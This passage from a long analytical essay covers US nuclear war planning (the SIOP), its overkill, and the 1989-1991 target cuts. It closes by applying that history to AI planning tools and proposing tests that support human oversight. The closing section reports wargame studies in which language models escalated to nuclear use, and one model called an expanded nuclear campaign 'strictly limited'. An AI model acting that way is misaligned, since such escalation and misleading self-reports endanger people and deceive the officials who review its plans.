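| Bomber base at Tiksi, in the Arctic | 17 | Soviet bombers would land there only after attacking the United States, and the weather made the base unusable for more than half the year. |
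| Missile-defence site near Moscow | 69 | The guidance required near-certain destruction, and SAC's intelligence staff expected the interceptors to be very effective. |
| Everything within 50 miles of Moscow | 689 | Klinger discovered this total by having all the plan's targets plotted on a map. |

The planners had also aimed weapons at Soviet tanks, the factory that built them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed the ore and the mine that produced it. An officer explained that if any of these survived, the Soviet Union could use it to start building tanks again. He did not consider what thousands of other explosions would have done to the country. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* gives another example, in which one weapon could have reached three targets, but the planners had arranged a separate attack on each.

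Reviewers could find unnecessary targets by comparing the plan with its guidance, but they could not tell whether the intelligence was right. Miller and Klinger thought it absurd to assign 69 weapons to the missile-defence site, but the number followed from the guidance and the intelligence estimate, so all 69 were still in the plan when they finished. Western inspectors saw the system after the Cold War and concluded that it could not have stopped a single warhead. GAO found a similar problem with estimates of how much blast Soviet targets could withstand. Some of these estimates had changed several times, but only one change followed from anything the Soviet Union had built.

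When Klinger also asked how the planners decided how many weapons they needed, an officer told him that they were not allowed to decide that. The rule dated from 1960, when admirals feared that the Air Force would use the plan to control the Navy's weapons and budget. The SIOP was therefore still the "capabilities plan" that General Decker had criticised in 1961, but Klinger needed months of work and inside help to rediscover this.

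Kaplan's account appears to rely heavily on Miller and Klinger, who had an interest in showing how bad the old plan was. But *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, published in the Los Angeles Times in April 1991 at the end of the review, supports parts of it. The article describes similar waste, including planned attacks on reserve airstrips and unmanned alternative command posts, and four or more weapons aimed at some underground command centres.

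Kaplan reports that the team cut the number of weapons the plan required from about 12,000 to 5,888, and would have cut more without several compromises. It also removed the targets in Eastern Europe, with the planning staff's cooperation. The requirement eventually fell to 3,500.

### Butler's examination from the inside

General George Lee Butler became SAC's commander in January 1991. He writes in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that nobody had shown him the whole plan before then, although he had worked on the policy behind it in Washington. His new post also made him director of the planning staff, so unlike Kistiakowsky and Miller, he could order the planners to change what he found.

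Butler says the plan had 12,500 targets and that he examined every one in detail over three years. After three months he was convinced it was the most "grotesque and irresponsible" war plan ever devised, except perhaps for its Soviet counterpart. He was horrified that its calculations still counted only blast damage, a flaw Kistiakowsky had complained about thirty years earlier. By the time he retired in 1994, the number of targets had fallen to 3,000.

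These figures are less certain than they sound. Butler would have had to examine more than 11 targets every day to cover 12,500 in three years while also running SAC, so he probably relied on his staff for much of the work. The Los Angeles Times gave the total in 1991 as about 8,500 targets in the Soviet bloc, while Kristensen's figure for the mid-1980s is 16,000. Butler may have been using a count from before the review, and the sources may not all have counted installations the same way.

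Cutting targets could not solve the older problem of launching under attack, because a shorter target list would not give a president more time to decide. In remarks quoted by Blair (2014), Butler says that the planners had never accepted the policy of absorbing a first attack before responding, and had instead built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

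### Who deserves the credit

According to the Los Angeles Times, military leaders rather than civilians had asked for the review. The newspaper quoted a former senior military official who thought the strategic forces had "taken on a life of their own". Its editorial *Dr. Strangelove Takes a Break* repeated the claim without further evidence. Later writers credit civilians. The Arms Control Association's review of Kaplan's book, for example, praises the "successful efforts" of Miller and other Pentagon civilians to cut the number of weapons.

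These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the people who asked for the review may not be the ones who carried it out. The newspaper reported that a small team of senior civilians had done the work, with little input from other agencies or the White House, and that the Joint Chiefs had endorsed the result. GAO's auditors, who interviewed officials from both groups, wrote that the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had started the review together. Butler had pushed for reform before he went to Omaha, while he was in charge of strategic plans for the Joint Chiefs.

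Most likely, then, Cheney and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs both wanted the review, Miller's office carried it out, and Butler took the cuts further. But according to Kaplan, officers on the Joint Staff fiercely resisted the review and were then stunned to learn how much SAC had kept from them.

### What the cuts imply about earlier plans

By January 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reviews Its Strategic Nuclear Deterrence Plans*, the Pentagon had cut the number of targets by more than a third since the fall of the Berlin Wall. About 10 percent of the targets disappeared because the Soviet army left Eastern Europe and the Warsaw Pact collapsed. The rest of the reduction came from interpreting the president's guidance more realistically and from counting the wider effects of nuclear explosions, such as fallout.

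If the original list had 8,500 targets, the total cut was more than 2,800. The changes in Eastern Europe account for about 850 of these. That is close to the 1,000 Eastern European targets the newspaper had reported in April, which included Bulgarian steel mills and Czechoslovak tank factories. The Pentagon removed the other 2,000 or so, almost a quarter of the list, without any comparable change in the outside world.

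The president's guidance had not changed either. Reagan's directive was still in force, and the officials conducting the review changed only the more detailed instructions below it. So by the Pentagon's own later reading, almost a quarter of the targets in the late 1980s had not been needed to carry out the president's policy.

This estimate calls for some caution because the January article gave the figures alongside a senior official's defence of the administration against the charge that it had done nothing. What counts as a "realistic" reading may also depend on the threat, and officials could accept a shorter list more easily in 1991 than in 1983. They expected to lose weapons under a new arms treaty, so they may have been fitting the list to a smaller arsenal, as earlier planners had fitted it to a larger one. The estimate does not apply to SIOP-62, which had different guidance.

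Cutting a quarter of the targets would also not have reduced deaths by a quarter, because many of the unnecessary targets were remote, like Tiksi, or so close to others that they would have suffered heavy damage anyway.

It is also unclear how far the planners started to count the wider effects, since Butler's own deputy on the planning staff cancelled the research into fire damage. The reviewers may have used these effects to decide which targets to remove from the plan, while the planners kept calculating damage the old way.

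### From the review to PDD-60

Miller's team asked how many weapons the existing policy needed, but not whether the policy was still right. The Los Angeles Times reported in January 1992 that Bush had not ordered a government-wide study of that question, which surprised experts inside and outside the government. SAC did commission its own study from a 25-person group led by Tom Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force. The group recommended keeping 5,000 long-range weapons, "plus or minus 20%", a range that included Miller's figure of 5,888. It also wanted to keep planning both limited and major attacks, and proposed a nuclear force for possible use against China and countries in the Third World.

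In January 1993 Bush and Yeltsin signed the START II treaty, which limited land-based missiles to one warhead each. Kaplan writes that officers at USSTRATCOM accepted the removal of extra warheads partly because Miller's review had shown that they had far more weapons than they needed.

The Clinton administration's Nuclear Posture Review of 1993 and 1994 had much less effect. In 1992, USSTRATCOM had already worked out which forces it preferred. According to Nautilus Institute's *STRATCOM's View*, these forces became the basis for the command's 1993 Sun City study and for the posture review. Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) concludes that Sun City "largely determined" the review's outcome. The civilians in charge therefore relied on analysis by the command that wrote the war plan.

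Janne Nolan, who interviewed participants for a study that Brookings (2016) has posted in part, emphasises politics instead. Mid-level officials disagreed, and the administration wanted to avoid a fight with its critics in Congress. This left senior leaders to choose between minor changes, and the final compromises mostly confirmed existing policy. Both explanations may be right, since officials who cannot agree on something new are likely to accept a proposal that is already complete. Miller's team had needed much less agreement because it had Cheney's support, few other agencies took part, and it could present its cuts as carrying out existing policy.

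After he retired, Butler was dismayed by what he called the "creeping re-rationalization of nuclear weapons". He objected particularly to officials' use of the idea of "rogue nations" to justify new roles for the weapons.

Clinton replaced Reagan's directive in November 1997 with Presidential Decision Directive (PDD) 60, which dropped the aim of prevailing in a long nuclear war. Butler had retired three years earlier, so he made all his cuts under guidance that still required the United States to prevail.

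## Why the plans outgrew the stated aims

The SIOP exceeded what presidents asked for, but it was closer to what they approved. In 1958 Eisenhower wanted an economical attack that would paralyse the Soviet Union, but in 1960 he accepted a study whose definition of victory required killing more than a third of the Soviet population. There are five main explanations for the size of the plans, including one that they did not outgrow their aims.

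### SAC's independence and interests

In his 1983 article on the origins of overkill, David Rosenberg focused on SAC. In Burr's summary, SAC's growing power and independence gave the Air Force a decisive advantage in disputes over nuclear strategy. The Army and Navy had serious doubts about massive attacks on long lists of targets, but they could not restrain the Air Force. The number of targets in intelligence estimates kept growing, which encouraged the Air Force to ask for more weapons.

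Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff in the early 1960s, gave a motive for the overkill in a 1980 interview that Burr quotes. He said SAC's officers were never satisfied that killing once was enough, and that overkill had "built up the prestige of SAC" and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". Johnson had watched the planners at work, but he was a naval officer describing a rival service almost two decades later.

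The Air Force had a lot of money at stake. Eisenhower's defence policy, the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons because they cost less than large armies. According to the Cato Institute (2013), the Air Force's annual budget authority rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960.

Air Force officers also looked for ways to win control of the planning. Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls advising the service to stop demanding command of the Navy's Polaris submarines, because the demand would provoke strong opposition. He suggested asking instead for a joint staff in Omaha, headed by SAC's commander with an admiral as his deputy. His memoir is good evidence that the Air Force wanted to control who wrote the plan, but not that SAC's planners added targets to win more money.

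### Caution at every stage

The planners could produce an enormous attack without anyone wanting one, because the safety margins at each stage multiplied, even when each was defensible. Lynn Eden similarly traces the planners' failure to account for fire damage to the specialists' routines rather than to ambition.

New knowledge could also increase the number of weapons in the plans. In the 1960s analysts began to consider the dust, ionised air and electromagnetic pulse that nuclear explosions produce. In a paper for the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), Rosenberg reports that these effects and the growth of the Soviet missile force seemed to push attacks on Soviet nuclear forces "beyond coherent calculation". The only answer appeared to be aiming even more weapons at the same targets as insurance, which made unintended damage to non-military targets more likely.

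### Guidance without follow-up

In the 1994 paper, Rosenberg attributed much of the responsibility to civilians. From 1945 to 1974, he wrote, the United States had no detailed national policy on how to use nuclear weapons. In 1948 the National Security Council set out to decide when and how the country might use them, but it ended up endorsing an Air Force paper that argued against limiting the military's options.

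In October 1953, Admiral Arthur Radford, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a more precise policy: the United States would first attack the forces fighting it or its allies, and would launch unrestricted nuclear strikes only in retaliation for similar strikes on the West. Eisenhower preferred the existing policy, which treated nuclear weapons as being as available as other munitions. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations issued no formal statement on war aims or nuclear use either, although the Joint Chiefs had made clear that they would find one valuable. The military therefore had few presidential instructions that it could have disobeyed.

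Henry Rowen, who had worked with Kaysen on the Berlin study and later ran RAND, brought the problem to public attention in 1975 with a study for a commission set up by Congress. The study described how the JSTPS produced the SIOP and, according to Burr, paid special attention to the difficulty of developing workable alternatives to massive attacks. Janne Nolan's *Guardians of the Arsenal* (1989) argued that civilian leaders announced new strategies but rarely followed them through to the war plan. Few people had the expertise to do so. The Nautilus Institute writes that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP, and even fewer understood how planners turned guidance into numbers of warheads.

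### Plans that served their purpose

Other scholars argue that American leaders wanted large attacks on Soviet forces for good political reasons, and that public doctrine hid this. As Gavin (2019) describes in *Rethinking the Bomb*, they reject the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that a country with enough survivable weapons to retaliate is secure and gains nothing from superiority. But the United States kept trying to reduce its own vulnerability and preserve its freedom of action abroad. Gavin quotes Brendan Green and Austin Long, who found that the United States "invested massive resources into intelligence capabilities for a first strike", including ways to track submarines and mobile missiles.

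Thousands of American weapons targeted at Soviet forces were not necessarily excessive if the goal was to destroy Soviet weapons before they could reach the United States or its allies. People who thought the number was excessive had mistaken assured destruction for the goal of the war plan.

Several documents support this view. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs gave top priority to destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs, and by 1955 planners had identified about 960 airfields as possible targets. NATO relied on nuclear weapons because its members had not raised the conventional forces they had promised, and its 1957 strategy rejected any concept of limited war with the Soviet Union. Under military guidance from the mid-1960s, quoted by the National Security Archive, American forces were to limit damage to the United States and its allies "to the maximum extent practicable".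 This was a real political aim, but it set no limit on the size of the plans.

The gap between doctrine and purpose may have lasted until the end of the Cold War. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations talked about strategic stability while using arms control to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour.

Whether large attacks could limit damage is a separate question. Rosenberg cites calculations made after the secret war study of September 1963. They assumed that the United States struck first, faced a medium-sized Soviet force and had a national civil defence programme. Under those assumptions, about 95 million Americans would die if the country had 950 Minuteman missiles, and 58 million if it had 1,950. A supporter of damage limitation could argue that the extra thousand missiles might save 37 million lives. A critic could answer that the country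 would be ruined either way, and that the Soviet Union could cancel the benefit by building more missiles of its own.

In a 1969 article, Herbert York called this neglect of the opponent's reply the "fallacy of the last move". *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017) cites the article in a debate about American strategy towards China.

Green developed the case in a book, *The Revolution that Failed*. Vipin Narang, in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), called it "a devastating strike on the logic and empirics" of the nuclear-revolution theory. In a separate *Book Review Roundtable*, Scott Sagan wanted Green to give more weight to organisations and bureaucracy, while another reviewer pointed to the defence industry. A third suggested testing the argument on the early and late Cold War. That matters here because much of the evidence concerns weapons the United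 States developed after it accepted rough equality in numbers with the Soviet Union, around 1970, and so cannot by itself explain SIOP-62.

### What the technology allowed

Small attacks were hard to prepare with the equipment of the 1960s. According to Rosenberg, retargeting the whole Minuteman force took up to 90 days until the mid-1970s, and changing one missile's target in an emergency took nine hours. A submarine that fired a single missile might reveal its position. Radar gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet attack, which left little time to judge its size. From 1971, satellites extended the warning time to perhaps 27 minutes.

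Poor accuracy also made attacks larger. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle in which half the weapons land. If a weapon destroys its target whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of success is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

The National Security Archive gives a CEP of 1.1 nautical miles for the first Minuteman and about 0.3 for the Minuteman II, which became available in late 1965. Suppose R is half a nautical mile and every missile works. One early Minuteman has a 13 percent chance of destroying the target, and one Minuteman II has an 85 percent chance. A planner who wants at least a 90 percent chance needs 17 early missiles but only two Minuteman IIs.

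Some writers have argued the opposite, that better accuracy encouraged governments to plan for fighting nuclear wars. In *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, MacKenzie criticises this argument as technological determinism. SIOP-62 supports his criticism, because it included about 800 military aiming points while missiles were still inaccurate.

### Cases that separate the explanations

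The explanations differ most clearly in what they imply would have made the plan smaller.

| Explanation | What should have reduced the plan |
|---|---|
| SAC's interests | Taking control of targeting away from SAC |
| Caution at every stage | Adding up the margins and limiting the total |
| Weak guidance and follow-up | Precise instructions, with outsiders checking the plan |
| Damage limitation | A weaker enemy, or a decision to give up the aim |
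| Technical limits | Accurate missiles, quick retargeting and durable communications |

The Army's and Navy's objections suggest that damage limitation does not fully explain the plans. Their leaders had the same guidance and the same enemy as the Air Force, but wanted a less destructive attack. They also had their own interests, such as money for conventional forces and Polaris. In 1956 and 1957, Army leaders were considering a total requirement of 151,000 nuclear weapons, most of them for the battlefield, so SAC was not alone in wanting more weapons. General Shoup and Kistiakowsky are better witnesses because the Marine Corps had only a small nuclear role and Kistiakowsky belonged to no service.

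General Power's decisions on SIOP-63 do not fit easily with the simplest version of the argument about SAC's interests. He chose a lower failure rate for missile warheads than SAC's representative wanted, and he lowered the estimate of bomber losses, although more pessimistic figures would have justified more weapons. But lower expected losses also made SAC's bombers look more useful, so his decisions do not settle the matter.

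Planners also added targets as weapons arrived. In the summer of 1961, American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental forces than officials had thought. If planners had been matching the attack to the threat, the next plan should have shrunk, but SIOP-63 had slightly more weapons than SIOP-62. Better intelligence can explain part of the increase, since it also located missile sites that planners had been unable to target. But the American stockpile had nearly doubled, from 12,305 weapons in 1959 to more than 23,000 in 1961, and planners had to find a use for every weapon the commanders committed.

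Technical limits explain the plans of the 1960s better than they explain later plans. Missiles became much more accurate after 1965, but the largest option in 1971 used about 900 more weapons than SIOP-62. New Soviet silos, which were harder to destroy, offset some of the gain in accuracy. The Air Force could retarget missiles much faster from the mid-1970s, but the SIOP had no truly limited options until the late 1980s.

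The survival of large options after civilians asked for small ones fits all five explanations, so it does little to show which is right. A comparison within McNamara's Pentagon is more useful. The Joint Chiefs' requirements in 1961 would have doubled the stockpile by the end of the decade. McNamara's office took over formally stating the requirements, and the stockpile levelled off at about 32,500 weapons. He put little pressure on the targeting planners once he had adopted assured destruction, and the basic design of SIOP-63 lasted for more than a decade. The enemy and the services were the same in both cases. The budget gave McNamara more power over purchases than over targeting, but he also supervised purchases much more closely.

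The cuts of 1989 to 1991 also suggest that the plan's growth is best explained by SAC's interests and weak oversight together. Officers had a reason to resist cuts, and secrecy let them succeed. Miller's team removed targets by rereading guidance that the president had not changed, so the president's purpose had not required all of them. SAC had as much reason as before to protect its plan, but civilians could now see the data, and Cheney supported them. This evidence is less clear because the Soviet threat was also declining, which made officials more willing to accept a shorter list.

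Caution at each stage explains why the numbers became so large, but not why they stayed large. Burke and Kistiakowsky had described the problem before SIOP-62 took effect, so officials who later left the rules unchanged had at least been warned what those rules would produce.

### Whether the planning failed

Calling the SIOP a failure of civilian control assumes that presidents wanted a smaller plan and could not get one. Rosenberg's two accounts differ on whether this was true of Eisenhower. In the 1983 article, as Burr summarises it, Eisenhower shared the Army's and Navy's concerns but could not change the outcome. In 1994 Rosenberg wrote that the lack of limits on planning "clearly reflected" Eisenhower's own views. Eisenhower did not want Soviet leaders to doubt that the United States would respond, and he believed a more terrible prospect would deter them better. He also knew any limits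 would help the Democrats, who accused him of letting the country fall behind. An overwhelming plan served these purposes, even if its details frightened him.

Kennedy declared in March 1961 that the United States would not strike first, but he sent the Pentagon no such directive. In August 1962 he interrupted a briefing on graduated steps for a war over Berlin to remark that in a European war "we will have no choice but to use nuclear weapons". As McNamara left office in 1968, he called the lack of more controlled responses "one of the main weaknesses in our posture today", though he could have pressed harder for them during his seven years as secretary. Nixon and Kissinger wanted small options more than their predecessors had, but they let the work drift for years. Weinberger and Cheney, whose civilian staff had obtained the targeting data, made the demands that produced results.

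It is also uncertain whether limited options would have been wise. A contributor to the *Book Review Roundtable* on Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* argues that a president who used any nuclear weapons would have strong reasons to use them massively, before the Soviet Union could respond, so efforts to find a middle course between surrender and all-out war "seemed doomed to fail". Rosenberg cites a mid-1980s study which found that even a limited Soviet attack on American nuclear forces would damage the command system enough to "encourage comprehensive retaliation". Harold Brown replied that even a small chance of stopping a nuclear war was worth preparing for.

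In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, Gavin points out that scholars are trying to explain a nuclear war that never happened, and that no method can give a definitive answer. Historians can judge whether planners followed their instructions, but not whether a president who could order a small nuclear strike would have stopped a war or been more willing to start one.

Some individual targets more clearly fell outside the stated aims. The 17 weapons aimed at Tiksi, a base for bombers returning from an attack, would neither have protected the United States from that attack nor helped a president keep the war small.

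## What the history suggests for war plans written by AI

Military planners now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work that the staff in Omaha did mostly by hand. Many of these tools contain a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. Most of the public evidence about the tools comes from the Pentagon, its contractors and the press, and nearly all of it is about conventional war.

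### What the systems do now

The most widely used system is Maven, made by the software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones and radar to identify possible targets. According to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, which relays a Reuters report, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered on 9 March 2026 that Maven become an official military programme. American forces were by then using it in a war with Iran, where it supported thousands of strikes in three weeks. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day and that about 900 strikes followed within 12 hours, but these figures are second-hand.

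Maven is also spreading into planning. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that it was moving into force disposition, modelling and simulation (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). He has also said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

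A newer project, Agent Network, uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, wanted such agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces the project's launch with three regional commands. It says the system will give commanders clear options "within seconds" and "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but it gives no test results.

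Thunderforge is closer to the work of the SIOP's planners. In March 2025 the Pentagon gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it, with the Pacific and European commands as the first users, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One (2025) lists its purposes as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". Several AI agents criticise a war plan in parallel and look for weaknesses that human planners have missed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. The Pacific command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Scale AI now claims a 36 percent cut in planning time in an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, but nobody appears to have verified the figure independently. The Air Force has tried another tool, WarMatrix, in a two-week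 wargame with more than 150 participants, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026).

Researchers have reported systems that go further. COA-GPT, a 2024 system summarised in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), drafted courses of action within seconds from a commander's description of a mission. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) claims to shorten planning by 60 to 75 percent, from 120–180 days to 45–72 days. Those figures support a cut of about 60 percent, since reaching 75 percent requires comparing the longest old cycle with the shortest new one.

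### AI and nuclear planning

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to conventional planning, intelligence and office work in the Pentagon's use of AI. Strategic Command, which inherited the SIOP, is still interested in the technology. Its commander, Richard Correll, expects that the first nation to use AI responsibly for tasks including planning and command will gain a "possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants to preserve human judgement. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites job advertisements from contractors, including one for a specialist to help model the command's "planning constructs". These advertisements show what contractors hope to build, but none of these sources describes AI choosing targets or assigning weapons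 in the nuclear war plan.

Official promises of human control cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, which comes after the plans are written. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar about decisions to use them. A government could keep this promise and still let software prepare the options. During the Cold War, American presidents largely kept the decision to themselves, but they could choose only among the attacks that the staff in Omaha had prepared.

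### How language models behave in simulated crises

Studies from 2024 found that language models tended to escalate in wargames. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

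At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, which a rule that simulated accidents raised to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines because the scenarios also differed. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

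The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. The results are therefore better evidence of how models behave under these rules than of what they would advise a president to do.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a very different design. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each of the resulting 9,514 questions to eight models five times. In the scenarios about escalation, nuclear use made up under 2 percent of every model's answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and together with nuclear use they made up between 8 and 23 percent of answers, depending on the model.

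The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent), which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

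Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot fully explain their contrasting results. Part of the contrast comes from how escalation is counted, since a game gives a model many turns on which to escalate. The benchmark also had no opponent, no score and no memory of earlier moves. Its multiple-choice questions left out responses such as private signals or requests for more information, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Some of them work for Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor, though they do not support using language models to make nuclear decisions.

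### The planning chain, stage by stage

A monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019) drew on the SIOP to suggest a similar plan for deterring and fighting cyberattacks, but it was not about AI. None of the sources compares the SIOP with war plans written by AI. The comparison below is an inference from the SIOP's history and the recent experiments.

Planning begins when somebody turns a president's intent into an objective. AI may make contradictions at this step easier to find, but the basic problem of establishing what the president intends would remain. In 1960 a language model might have detected that the planners' new instructions ignored Eisenhower's condition for attacking China. It could not have resolved the conflict, because he had approved both the condition and the study behind the instructions. Some intentions also cannot be stated in advance. According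 to the Senate Armed Services Committee, when senators asked Correll about recommending the use of nuclear weapons, he answered that it was "difficult to be precise" because the circumstances would determine which factors mattered.

The greatest danger is in the next stage, when planners turn the objective into something they can measure. The SIOP's planners used blast damage and industrial floor space as proxies for whether a country could go on fighting. If the proxy is poor, a faster program only produces the wrong plan sooner. It may also raise the score in ways that a human planner would have recognised as pointless. Payne's territory score is a small example, since it measured success in a crisis by a quantity that rose with escalation.

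Checking a plan against official documents would not solve this. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* reports 91 percent precision in judging consistency with military doctrine. SIOP-62 might have done well on such a test, because Admiral Burke himself accepted that the planners' ground rules allowed them to use every committed weapon. Those rules were a large part of what was wrong with the plan.

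AI could make it much easier to assign weapons to targets, which took the staff more than three months for SIOP-63. Modern software could plausibly produce many complete plans in hours and show what each plan would gain from its last hundred weapons. But if the instructions required a use for every weapon, the software would assign them all, even if some added little.

Software can also apply constraints more strictly than the planners of 1962, who exceeded the fallout limits. *IFPV* (2026), an experimental planning system, checks hard constraints before it carries out a language model's plan and then tests the plan in a simulated battle. In its own tests, this raised mission success by 19.4 percent compared with a language model that planned in one step. But such a check is only as good as its definitions. A program using the planners' 1980s definition of "city" would have approved their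 meaningless option to spare cities. Labels can also mislead. The SIOP's planners used the word "limited" loosely, and GPT-5.2 likewise described one of its attacks as "strictly limited to military targets" when it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign.

AI could change review more than any other stage, for better or worse. Franklin Miller's team needed months to learn how the SIOP's planners had reached their numbers. A well-designed program could record the rule, data and estimate behind each assignment and show them immediately. A language model's written explanation is weaker evidence of how it made a choice because, as Payne points out, a stated reason may be a justification produced after the fact.

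The volume of plans could also overwhelm the reviewers. If NDTV's figures are right, American forces carried out one strike every 48 seconds for 12 hours. Many officers work at the same time and may have prepared targets beforehand, so this rate does not show how carefully they checked each one. But a staff that receives new options within seconds will find it hard to examine the assumptions behind them. Officials could use AI to check the plans too, but if the planning and checking programs relied on the same data and criteria, the arrangement would resemble the one Burke criticised in 1960, when the planners were to test their own plan.

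### Objections to the comparison

SAC's interests and weak oversight explain the SIOP's excessive growth better than computers do, and the staff made the plan's main decisions by hand. A program has no service budget to defend, so it might propose fewer weapons than a SAC officer would have. But a military organisation would still write the program's instructions, supply its estimates and decide who could see them, so the same interests could shape the plan before any calculation began. The program's output would then look more neutral than it was. A language model would also add its own tendencies, since Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between almost every pair of models in the escalation scenarios.

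Language models also differ from allocation programs. *IFPV* notes that language models invent unsupported content and have substantial limitations in formal planning. A sensible designer would leave the assignment of weapons to conventional optimisation software, which can be checked mathematically. The comparison with the SIOP is therefore weak for that stage, but it is stronger for the earlier ones, where a language model might read the guidance and suggest objectives, target categories and damage criteria for the other software to use. An error in those suggestions would carry into an otherwise correct calculation.

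The objection that nuclear targeting is unusual is more serious. The SIOP's planners never saw their plan used, so they could not learn from the results. Conventional planners can look at yesterday's strikes and change today's, and they may discover a bad criterion within days. Their weapons are also far less destructive. The SIOP is therefore a poor guide to the daily use of Maven in a war. It is more relevant to plans that a staff prepares years ahead, keeps secret and may have to carry out at short notice, such as plans for the opening of a war between major powers.

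### Tests for a planning system

The faults in the SIOP suggest several tests that officials could run on an AI planning system before relying on it.

Reviewers from outside the planning staff should receive the target data, damage criteria, instructions and software, and try to reproduce the number of weapons in the plan without the planners' help. If they cannot, they do not yet know why the plan uses that many weapons. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study of military decision-support systems, recommends making more data digitally available to those systems, and the reviewers would need access to the same data.

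They should then vary the assumptions one at a time. For a plan with 1,000 identical aiming points, the damage formula gives the following weapon totals, depending on the required probability of destroying each target and the chance that a single weapon succeeds.

| Required probability | Weapons if each has a 50% chance | 60% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
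| 90% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 97% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 7,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

The same targets could require anywhere from 1,000 to 7,000 weapons. Officials who see only the finished plan learn just one of these numbers. If they see the whole table, they can ask who chose 97 percent and what the country would lose by accepting 90 percent.

Officials could also test whether the system was producing what General Decker called a capabilities plan. They could take a case in which the available weapons already meet the objective, double the number of weapons and run the system again. If the attack grows although the objective and the enemy have not changed, the system is assigning weapons because they are available, and it fails the test, as SIOP-62 would have.

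A language model needs further checks because its answers vary. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the order of the options and changing the country involved. A planning staff could do the same with its guidance. It could also add or remove a deadline, since Payne's results suggest that time pressure may alter a model's choices. A human planner needs to give a reason for any target that appears in only some of the runs.

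Officials also need to know whether their own review works. They could secretly add a few targets that the guidance does not justify, such as an Arctic base that the enemy's bombers have already left, and count how many the reviewers find in the time they would have in a crisis. If the reviewers miss most of them, the staff should slow the planning or approve fewer options at once.

Finally, the president or a senior official should test the system with an exercise, requesting a small attack without warning the planners. The request should state a political purpose and a maximum number of weapons. The exercise should continue until the forces have orders they could carry out, because a plan alone does not show that the orders would reach them. Intelligence analysts who have not seen the request should then estimate the size of the attack from what the enemy's sensors would detect.
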